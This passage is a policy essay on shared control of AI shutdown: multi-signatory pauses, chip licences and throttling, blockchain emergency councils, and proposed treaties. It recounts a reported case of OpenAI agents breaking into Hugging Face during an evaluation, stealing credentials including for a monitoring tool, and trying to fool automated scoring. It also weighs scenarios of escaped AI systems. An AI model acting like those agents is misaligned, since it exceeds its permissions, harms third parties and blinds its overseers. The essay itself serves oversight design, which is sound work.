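Automatic triggers would shorten the decision instead. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. The company is also developing a way to end evaluations when nobody responds to the alert. Seven signatories in different time zones would probably need more than an hour, and an automatic trigger could act while they were asleep.

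Dangerous runs are rare, so most automatic stops would be mistakes. Suppose one run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would flag on average about 100 harmless runs and 0.9 dangerous ones, so more than 99% of the stops would be false alarms. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each paused a single run for an hour, but not if each shut down a data centre.

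Whoever writes the trigger also gains some control of the switch, because a sensitive trigger could repeatedly stop a competitor's system. The signatories should approve the trigger and its limits by the same vote as any other rule change.

### Quick to pause, slow to prolong

A short pause does less damage than an indefinite shutdown, so it can require fewer approvals. Any two of seven signatories might be able to pause a system for 48 hours, while five would have to agree to keep it off for longer. If fewer than five agreed, the system would restart after the 48 hours.

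A 48-hour pause would have given OpenAI enough time to link the agents to Hugging Face, which it did the day after the alert, but not enough for an outside review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their reviews on 26 August. Signatories who wanted such a review before a restart would have needed five votes to extend the pause.

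A stop command signed by two parties is the simplest way to start a pause, but a hostile owner can block it. The same rule can work through licences. A chip could normally require six of seven signatures for its daily licence, so two refusals would stop it. After 48 hours without a licence, it would accept any three signatures, so keeping it off would take five refusals. The chip would need a clock that the owner could not change.

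If each signatory is available 95% of the time, at least two of the seven will be missing 4.4% of the time, so this version would pause the chips by accident about 16 times a year. Three stolen keys would also be enough for a thief who kept licences from reaching the chip for two days. The signed order is better when the owner is likely to obey.

Either version needs a limit on repeated pauses. Without one, the same two signatories could keep the system off indefinitely by renewing their pause every 48 hours. If each signatory could join only one pause per quarter, seven signatories could form at most three separate pairs and stop the system for no more than six days a quarter.

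The rule could instead keep the system off until five signatories agreed to restart it. A deadlock would then leave a dangerous system off, but any three signatories could prolong a mistaken pause. This rule makes sense for an experimental model that has just broken into another company's computers, but much less sense for chips that hospitals depend on.

### Emergency powers on blockchains

Some blockchain networks already divide emergency powers in these ways, and at least one has used them to respond to a large theft. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has a security council that can act without a public vote. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* quotes an investigator who reported the theft about an hour after it happened.

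The council froze about $71 million of the proceeds at 11:26 pm New York time on 20 April. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the date as 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 am on the 21st, an hour after the freeze. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026) gives the vote as "9-12", evidently meaning that nine of the 12 members approved.

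In this case detection was quick, and deciding on a response and preparing it took nearly all of the two to three days. The freeze covered about a quarter of the stolen value. It has no expiry date, so the money stays frozen until Arbitrum's wider governance votes to release it. That is a reasonable default for stolen money, since the thief has no claim to it.

Optimism, another Ethereum network, makes pausing easier than changing the system. In 2024, the Optimism Foundation's *Protocol Upgrade #8* raised the security council's approval threshold from 4 to 10 of its 13 members. The same upgrade let the foundation pause withdrawals by itself, without giving it the council's other powers. A further upgrade in March 2025 made that pause quicker to use.

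A coding mistake can undo such a division of authority. Spearbit (2025), a group of security auditors, found that an Optimism function for extending a pause could also start one. If an AI switch had the same flaw, signatories authorised only to extend a pause could start one. Auditors should test what each group can do with every function rather than rely on the function's name.

Other systems put time limits on emergency powers. ZKsync's security council can lift a freeze at any time, and anyone can lift it once the freeze period has passed, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2024). The audited version had dropped the waiting period between freezes. An AI switch should have one, because repeating a short pause is the easiest way to abuse it.

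At the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, the emergency council's authority has an expiry date. The council can only cancel proposals, which takes four of its eight members. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council* records a vote in favour of another two-year term after the council's authority expired on 24 July 2026. The proposal to put that renewal into effect, avsa.eth's *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, failed. An expiry date prevents an emergency power from outliving its support, but it can also end a power that people agree they want if they can't agree on how to renew it.

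Maker, the organisation behind the Dai digital currency, chose a different safeguard for its emergency shutdown. Holders of its MKR token could trigger the shutdown by permanently giving up a set quantity of the token, which made a false alarm expensive for whoever raised it. A deposit would also discourage frivolous pauses of AI systems, but it would favour rich signatories, since a small regulator might hesitate to risk its budget on an uncertain warning.

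### When stopping does the harm

A wrongful stop can injure people who have nothing to do with the suspected system. Say a pause does harm W whether or not the alarm is real, and carrying on does harm D if it is. If the alarm has probability p of being real, pausing is better when

pD > W.

Suppose an uncontrolled attack would do $100 million of damage. If pausing a set of research chips costs $2 million, the signatories should pause them when they think the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. If the chips also serve hospitals and a pause would do $40 million of harm, they should wait until the chance is above 40%. Money is a poor measure of harms like a missed diagnosis, but the example shows how the same evidence can justify stopping one group of chips and not another.

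Pausing a training run usually does little harm, because developers regularly save the model and can resume from the last saved version. Large runs already recover from several interruptions a day this way. A medical service that relies on AI has no such safeguard. Radiologists could probably read urgent scans without AI for an hour, but after a few days the backlog would delay other patients' treatment. Signatories might therefore allow a two-day emergency pause for research chips and a two-hour pause for chips that serve hospitals.

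Optimism (2024) calls its approach "safety over liveness", meaning it would rather halt the network temporarily than let an error cause losses. This suits a financial ledger, where most users can wait a day for their money, but not a hospital, where a halt can itself be unsafe. Stopping too late also puts hospitals at risk because, as Forlini points out, uncontrolled agents could attack one.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) recommends fail-safes in systems such as power grids and stock markets, so that an AI failure does not spread through them. These fail-safes would also make a deliberate stop safer. If a hospital can switch to another supplier or to a simpler program on its own computers, W is smaller and the signatories can act on weaker evidence.

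Separating different kinds of work would also reduce W. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type of work, type of agent or task. Such a partial shutdown could stop every cybersecurity test while leaving customers' services running. However, it depends on correct labels, and an owner could try to keep a forbidden job going by labelling it as medical. If the signatories do not trust the labels, they could require different kinds of work to run on separate chips with separate licences.

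### Slowing instead of stopping

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes slowing AI chips down while they run. The design restricts the flow of data to a chip's calculating units instead of turning the units off. It has four controls, which the researchers tested on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older AI chip.

The controls affect the two phases of a language model's work differently. The model reads the user's text in the first phase, called prefill, and writes the answer one token at a time in the second, called decode. The table shows how much each control slowed the two phases at its strongest setting, which cut the resource to an eighth or made the delay eight times longer.

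| What the control restricts | Loss of speed when reading | Loss of speed when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cache, a store of data shared across the chip | 80% | 3% |
| How soon the cache answers a request | 3% | 80% |
| How often the cache can send data | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the small memory beside each group of calculating units | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both phases much, so signatories would need to use at least two together. Most pairs slow a chip by less than their separate effects would suggest, because both controls restrict the same flow of data, so the signatories would need measurements for each combination.

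The controls switch in one clock cycle, and the speed settles at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second they take 57 microseconds. Either delay is negligible compared with the time people take to decide. Each control would add at most roughly 10,000 one-bit storage elements, which is very little on a chip with billions of transistors.

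The researchers also tested six programs that were not language models, including scientific and graphics software. The memory controls slowed these far less than they slowed AI, except for a physics simulation that relied on the same small memory. Turning off whole calculating units slowed nearly everything. Because the memory controls mainly slow AI, they are useful in a data centre that does mixed work, but they would slow a harmless language model, such as a hospital's, as much as the one that had caused the alarm.

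Throttling gives signatories more time to decide. A chip slowed by 80% takes five times as long to do the same calculation. Agents also spend time waiting for other computers to respond, which throttling doesn't affect. If agents normally spent half their time waiting, their work would take three times as long, and one day's warning would become three days. The owner could cancel the effect by spreading the work over more chips, so the signatories would have to slow every chip the owner could use.

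The paper does not say who would give the order, and it notes that an opponent may try to block an order from outside the chip. Operating licences could solve this by including a speed limit. A chip might run at full speed with five signatures, run at a fifth of that speed with three, and stop with fewer than three. If a few signatories were absent, a hospital's service would then slow down instead of stopping. All of this assumes that the owner cannot alter the chip, and so far the controls exist only in simulation.

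### Who tells the signatories

In the first hours of an emergency, the developer may be the only party that knows what its system is doing, so by withholding information the developer can influence every vote on whether to stop it.

Even an outside review can be limited, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work. That period included the attack but not the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue or OpenAI's response on 19 July. The days left out would have been the most useful to signatories judging whether the company could be trusted to restart.

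The outside researchers still disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents tried to deceive the scoring system but does not give this as the motive for the attack. Signatories might be more willing to restart a model that took a shortcut than one that went to such lengths to hide what it had done.

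Hugging Face, the victim, was a useful second source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would usually take days. But the company could not tell which model was behind the events, so if it had alerted the signatories on 16 July, they would not have known whose chips to stop. The connection became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials and Hugging Face recognised them from its own investigation.

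The secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. A group that relied on that tool could no longer have assumed that a lack of alarms meant nothing was wrong. Signatories should therefore accept reports directly from victims and cloud companies, and keep copies of the developer's logs on machines that the developer cannot change.

Independent evidence takes time to collect, which is another reason to separate the decision to pause a system from the decision to extend the pause. Two signatories could pause the system based on the developer's first report, and the vote to extend the pause or restart the system could wait for at least one report from someone else.

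### Systems spread over many operators

OpenAI's agents used accounts on four outside services, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents without anyone else's help, though it still had to remove files they had left elsewhere. Although OpenAI was trying to cooperate, it did not find the last version of the main model in its own systems until 29 July, ten days after the alert of 19 July.

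If several companies run a system, the slowest one determines when it stops. Suppose each of ten operators has a 90% chance of obeying an order within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Signatories can raise this chance by agreeing on the form of the order in advance and testing it with each operator, so that nobody has to ask a lawyer during the emergency whether the signatures are valid. Chips with short licences also help, because they stop when the licence expires even if an operator does not respond.

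Barnett and colleagues think a dangerous system would be relatively simple to shut down, technically, if it ran only in data centres. If it had spread to many personal computers, they think finding every copy could be effectively impossible. They list some extreme measures for further research: cutting off parts of the power grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using cyberweapons. The first two would also shut down hospitals, so a wrongful stop would do enormous harm.

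A less destructive approach is to make it harder for an escaped system to spread. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online banks and freelance marketplaces could check that their customers are real people, which would deprive the system of computers, money and human help.

### What a drill should measure

A drill should time each of the five stages separately, because a single total would not show which delay most needs fixing. Detection accounted for 97% of the delay in OpenAI's case, so practising only the shutdown would have taught the company little. The organisers should plant a realistic warning without telling the signatories or the developer's staff when to expect it. Some drills should take place at weekends, because the agents entered Hugging Face on a Saturday and the alert that exposed them came on a Sunday.

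The drill's organisers should also record how many signatories responded, what evidence they had from sources other than the developer, and how many understood the order they were signing. Inspectors should then count the chips still running and search for copies of the model missing from the developer's list. Hospitals and other users should switch to their backups during the drill and report what failed. The organisers should time the restart too, because slow restarts make signatories reluctant to order a pause.

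In some drills, the right response should be to do nothing. If the organisers measure only speed, a group that stops the chips at every alarm will score very well. False warnings, including some with forged signatures or a misleading report from the developer, would show how often the group stops a system wrongly.

A few successful drills do not prove that a switch is reliable. If it passes eight quarterly tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The signatories can test parts of it far more often by letting the licences on a small random sample of chips lapse every day. After 300 such tests without a failure, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of lapsed licences would fail to stop a chip. Full drills would still be necessary because the daily tests do not measure whether people will respond.

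## Placing the switch under a law or treaty

Drills can show that the signatories can stop a system, but their authority to do so has to come from a law, or from a treaty if they represent several countries. Researchers have proposed several international agreements to control AI chips or large training runs. They differ most in who could refuse.

### Who would sign and who could refuse

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with international safeguards. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had found compliant. The core members would be the United States, Taiwan,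 the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control most of the supply chain.

This agreement would control the supply of new chips, so it could not stop a system already running. A country that lost access could keep using its old chips, although Belfield expects them to become outdated within years or even months. Each member would decide on its own exports, so an importer would in effect need permission from every country that controls an essential step.

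Shared control of the chips comes in the third of four phases, after a chip registry and audits. Belfield describes this multiparty control as "akin to distributing a veto". In the same phase, members could also require remote enforcement, in which a chip needs a continuing certificate from one counterparty. If members adopted remote enforcement without multiparty control, that counterparty alone would hold the switch.

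Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of agreement that could use FlexHEG chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips provide evidence of what they have computed, and governments retaliate by ordinary means if a rival breaks the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and the rules change only when all or most members sign an update. The members then share control over the rules but do not approve each training run.

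Either kind of agreement could add operating licences. Aarne and Petrie would use them to address the "missing chips problem", in which a government hides chips in a secret data centre and claims to have lost them. If the other members could refuse to license the missing chips, the government could not use any it had hidden. If it had really lost them, it would lose nothing more by agreeing to this arrangement.

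The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines eleven mechanisms, including export controls, a chip registry and limits built into hardware, to prevent training runs above a compute threshold. Because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute, a panel of experts would regularly revise the threshold. Regulators could also change it quickly, just as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

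A regulator's power to change a compute threshold quickly could undermine a shared switch. If five of seven signatories must approve any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, but one regulator can raise the threshold to 10²⁶ by itself, that regulator can exempt every run between the two figures. Raising the threshold should require at least as many signatures as approving a run.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) come closest to an actual treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen draft articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that some existing models already exceed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors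 at the training site.

| Proposal | Who would sign | What needs approval | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Allied chip-producing countries | Exports of advanced chips, and perhaps later large training runs | Any country that controls an essential step, or any party to a multiparty lock |
| FlexHEG ruleset | A few major states or blocs | Changes to the rules on chips | Any one of them |
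| Compute Pause Button | Licensing authorities | Training above a threshold | A licensing authority, or an automatic limit in the hardware |
| Superintelligence draft | The United States and China | Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Either country |

### One treaty, two vetoes

The superintelligence draft shares control mostly through people instead of cryptography. Starting a medium-sized training run requires 2-of-2 approval. A technical body can order a pause in the run if its monitoring reveals worrying abilities, but each member of the treaty's Executive Council can veto that body's decisions. The Council at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could veto a pause on one of its own companies.

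The draft also lets the technical body choose among several ways of monitoring chips, one of which would allow the Council to disable them remotely. This is the draft's closest equivalent to a shared shutdown switch. Because the Council acts only by consensus, the United States and China would each have to agree before anyone disabled their chips. The switch would therefore work best against countries without a seat on the Council.

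The same rule weakens inspections. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consensus, and so does a finding that a country has broken the agreement. Either government could block an inspection of its own secret data centre and then block a finding against it. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this, and the technical body must give both countries all the information it has.

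By contrast, a single member can use the most forceful means of stopping a system. If it has credible evidence that someone is about to develop superintelligence, it may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless there is an emergency. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a country with a seat could block any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues rightly point out that no agreement can prevent a country from defending itself. But letting one member act alone brings back the unilateralist's curse in a situation where a mistaken judgement could start a war.

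In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention two hardware options that they leave out of the treaty. One is for the United States and China to install kill switches in each other's data centres. Each government would then have sole control of the switches in its rival's data centres. The other is a lock on all new chips that requires continuing approval from several parties. Control would then be fully shared, and the lock could stop the chips of a country that left the agreement.

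### Changing the rules on the chips

Aarne and Petrie work out in more detail how several governments could control a set of rules. They start with a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer installs in each chip's guarantee processor. Every approver must sign new rules. When the current rules expire, the chips lock unless their owners have installed newer rules or enough approvers have extended the old ones.

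A group of smaller countries could share one approver's seat. Another option is a supermajority vote in which countries, and perhaps some large companies, have different numbers of votes. If a new rule needs 67 of 100 votes, blocking it takes 34, so a country with 30 could be outvoted. Its rivals could then vote to slow down a type of chip that it mainly used, or threaten to do so unless it shared its technology.

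Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules, which would in effect make them approvers. A country unsure whether it would end up in the majority might still accept the supermajority requirement as protection against a rival that became too powerful.

Expiry dates make owners install stricter rules eventually, but not all on the same day. A government could wait until its rivals had updated their chips, and then be the only one still able to run a newly banned computation. Remote attestation would reveal which rules each chip was using, unless the government claimed that some of its chips had gone missing. Giving each software version a shorter lifetime would reduce the time a government could hold out. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the first versions, which are likely to have bugs, and longer once the software is stable.

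A deadlock among three approvers, A, B and C, shows how these parts work together. New rules need all three signatures, an extension needs two, and the current rules expire on 1 April. In February, researchers discover that a certain kind of training run produces dangerous models. A and B want to ban it, but C is halfway through such a run and refuses to sign.

A and B cannot impose the ban. If they extend the old rules, C can finish its run. If they both refuse, every chip locks on 1 April, including their own, because C cannot extend the rules alone. They could use this threat to bargain, perhaps offering C an extension if it pauses the run and submits the model for testing. C's answer will depend on whether it thinks A and B would shut down their own data centres.

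The number of signatures needed for an extension determines who can make such a threat.

| Signatures needed to extend | Can C keep the old rules in force alone? | Can A and B together lock the chips? | Can C lock the chips alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 of 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 of 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters most if C has secretly bypassed the lock on its own chips. When an extension needs only two signatures, A and B still can't stop C's training run, but they don't lose their own computers.

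A baseline ruleset, the short list of computations that a chip always allows, would make the deadlock less damaging. On 1 April the chips would fall back to this list instead of locking. C's run would stop, along with A's and B's research, but hospitals could keep using approved models. A and B could carry out their threat more easily because they would lose less. Aarne and Petrie think a generous enough baseline could make extensions unnecessary, though major states would probably not accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research. They also doubt that early versions of the hardware could support a baseline.

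Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. This is meant to stop approvers from signing a ban and then secretly extending the old rules. Nobody has yet worked out the details.

They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest way to build one is to make updates optional, since owners will install only those that let them do more. A ratchet protects owners from abusive new rules, but it prevents the signatories from fixing a loophole or banning the dangerous run in the example. It might suit the period after a serious accident, when governments could ban nearly all large computations and then exempt those they found to be safe. Even then, better algorithms might make smaller computations dangerous, and the signatories could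 not lower the limit.

### Would a government gain by cheating?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep to such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each of them. If one cheats, the agreement collapses and they race to develop AI. The winner gets W and the loser gets 0. With probability d the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, and both get 0. If the first to cheat has a probability q of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, cheating is worth W(1 − d)q on average. The agreement is stable as long as

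W(1 − d)q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that W is at most 1.5 and d at least 0.1. (The main text of their report mistakenly gives 1.5 as the minimum for W.) Their figure for W is a compromise between a government that values land and resources in proportion to their amount, which would put W between 2 and 10, and one content with its present position, which would put it near 1. Their figure for d draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raise this to 10% because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous and because they also count lesser catastrophes.

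With these figures, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could detect cheating quickly enough to keep a cheater's chances below that. The table shows the results of their formula for other values.

| Value of winning (W) | Highest safe q if the risk of catastrophe is 10% | Highest safe q if the risk is 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 99.5% |
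| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% |

If the rivals were evenly matched and each noticed cheating immediately, q would be about 50%. An agreement between governments that valued winning at 3 would therefore fail at a 10% risk of catastrophe, however good the inspections were. The result depends heavily on how much each government wants to win, which inspectors can't measure.

Aarne and Petrie also state that the agreement is stable for any value of q if d is greater than 1/W, but their own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. The error makes the agreement look less stable than it is when W = 1.5, where the correct threshold is 33% rather than 67%, and more stable than it is when W = 4, where the correct threshold is 75% rather than 25%.

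A more serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that losing the race counts as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see their people killed. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the highest safe q would fall from 74% to 65%.

The condition also assumes that each side expects the other to comply. Suppose q is 70%. Under the original assumptions, cheating first is worth 0.945, slightly less than the 1 from cooperation, but being cheated is worth only 0.405. If a government thinks there is a probability s that its rival is about to cheat, and that it can still move first, it does better to wait only if

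(1 − s) + 0.405s > 0.945.

This holds only if s is below about 9%, so even a small suspicion could end the agreement. If faster detection reduced q to 55%, a government could tolerate a suspicion of up to about 66%. Faster detection is therefore useful even when nobody is cheating, because it makes false rumours less dangerous.

Aarne and Petrie think that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one that locks chips to a set of rules. A country that discovers cheating under a verification-based agreement can immediately use its own chips without restriction. If its chips were locked, they would still obey the rules while the cheater's did not, which would give the cheater more time to build a lead. If a verification-based agreement suddenly collapsed, however, a very fast race could start, because all the unrestricted chips would already be in place.

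This is a strong argument against starting with a global shared lock. Governments could sensibly start by verifying one another's training runs and using joint licences only for missing chips. They could extend the lock to all chips once they had good evidence that nobody could bypass it.

In the model, a leading country that had an 80% chance of winning and put W at 1.5 would prefer the agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing country could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

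### Sovereignty, armies and blocs

Any treaty that lets foreigners refuse a licence takes some control of a country's computers away from its government. Aarne and Petrie reply that members would also gain something. A country falling behind in AI would keep a lasting say over the rules, which it would not have if a rival won the race. A country able to make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing chips without locks, but the others would have time to respond.

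The superintelligence draft is harsher on countries that withdraw. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After that it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify these terms by arguing that superintelligence developed anywhere would endanger everyone, but a government that doubts this would have little reason to sign.

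Military exemptions are hard to avoid, because few armed forces would let a rival's inspectors examine their computers. The draft offers sensitive sites more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners, but does not exempt them from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate per chip, an exempt military data centre with 10,000 of them could do it in about 28 hours. Buterin's scheme would allow no exemptions.

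Powerful members might also direct how the others vote. All five core members of the Secure Chips Agreement are American allies or partners, and Belfield thinks the agency that judged compliance would probably exclude China. A 3-of-5 threshold among those countries would do little to reassure Beijing. Belfield replies that the United States and its allies already restrict chip exports to China, and that the agreement would at least offer China a way to get those restrictions lifted. That would improve China's position but still give it no share in the decisions.

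Aarne and Petrie suggest a technical safeguard for two blocs that distrust each other. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor, and a chip would run only when both processors gave the same answer. Each bloc could also build one of two nested enclosures. Countries outside the blocs could trust the chips as long as they did not expect the two blocs to conspire. The safeguard protects the hardware against secret changes but does not make the votes independent.

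Critics of the NPT say it unfairly divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. Belfield expects a similar complaint from large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The superintelligence draft would entrench the present powers even more. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Since changes to the Council also require consensus, either the United States or China could keep new members out.

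Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can act quickly and that its membership reflects who leads in AI. They add that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Even if that is right, it does not mean the two leaders of 2025 should hold permanent seats. A treaty could instead give them ten-year seats and then require a new vote.

### Chips and training runs outside the agreement

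A shared lock has no effect on chips that lack it, but the supply chain is still narrow enough to make it difficult to produce such chips in secret. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

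China is the main exception. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that China was years, if not decades, away from an independent supply chain. A year later, Scher and colleagues described a growing Chinese supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips. An agreement among American allies alone would probably encourage China to build more. This is a good reason to include China from the beginning, even if negotiations take longer.

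Existing chips are a more immediate problem. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily governments could find data centres of different sizes, along with the time each would need for a run at the draft's upper limit.

| H100 chips in one place | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | The draft allows it without monitoring |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
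| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips might therefore escape detection and still complete a run at the treaty's limit in less than two weeks. Inspectors would need sales records, whistleblowers and tips from suppliers to find it. The draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them asylum, and these protections may help more than satellites in finding a site this small.

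Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could in theory reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, if slow connections between them caused no delay. The draft treats chips working on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into this kind of training method. The cluster rule would make the run illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were working together.

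Distributed training already works on a modest scale. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect reported training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 machines across three continents. Each machine had eight H100s, half the number that the draft would allow without monitoring. Training the model on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is six times the level at which the draft would require approval, but 6% of its upper limit.

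Progress in algorithms makes small sites more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which 16 chips could supply in nine days. A lock that covered only large clusters would therefore protect less each year, so they would restrict research into better general-purpose AI as well as the use of chips. Governments would find the research restriction much harder to enforce, and many scientists would object to it.

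### The politics of a switch in the chip

Governments and companies have already argued over much weaker hardware controls. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported. Exporters would also have to report chips that went to the wrong place or user.

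One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip 8,000 kilometres farther away than it should be would add at least 80 milliseconds to the round trip. (Belfield gives the difference between Europe and China as a few microseconds, which is far too small.) The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel, so the chip cannot appear closer to the server than it is.

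On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a company blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, opposed kill switches, arguing that they would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s. It gave officials a way to read protected messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

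Under the bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would set the requirement and receive the reports, and no foreign government, court or independent auditor would share control. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill gives the power to a single government, although verifying a chip's location does not by itself stop the chip.

A shared switch would address part of China's complaint, because Beijing could hold a key and examine the design. It would not fully answer Reber's objection, because attackers could target any circuit that can disable a chip, however many people control it. Aarne and Petrie propose an open design and would require its developers to justify every choice to international reviewers. That should make hidden weaknesses less likely, but Nvidia would have to let outsiders influence part of its most valuable product. The company has little commercial reason to agree unless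 governments require the same of its competitors.

### Judging a draft

The number of signatures is only one part of a law or treaty on shared control. The table lists six other provisions to check and applies them to the superintelligence draft, whose articles are specific enough to test.

| Provision | What to ask | What the superintelligence draft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Can one authority choose enough signatories to control the result? | Inspectors represent the United States and China, and the two governments jointly choose the head of the technical body |
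| Removal | Can the others replace a signatory who is absent, corrupt or under threat? | Both governments must agree to dismiss the head of the technical body, and neither can lose its Council seat without its own consent |
| Publication | Must signatories publish their decisions and reasons? | A country that takes protective action must explain itself publicly, but inspectors need not publish approvals or refusals |
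| Appeal | Can someone affected go to a body that did not make the decision? | Governments can take disputes to the Council, but a developer has no right of appeal |
| Liability | Who pays for a wrongful stop? | No article provides compensation |
| Expiry | Which powers end unless someone renews them? | Emergency changes to the limits last 30 days without Council approval, but the treaty has no end date |

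The draft is weakest on removal and appeal. If a regulator wrongly halted a company's training run, the company could not appeal to an independent court. A government that abused its veto would still keep it.

If the chips depend on operating licences, a treaty's expiry could stop them all, because its signatories may no longer have the authority to issue licences. The treaty should therefore specify whether the chips will lock, fall back to a baseline ruleset or run freely when it ends, and who must sign the last update.
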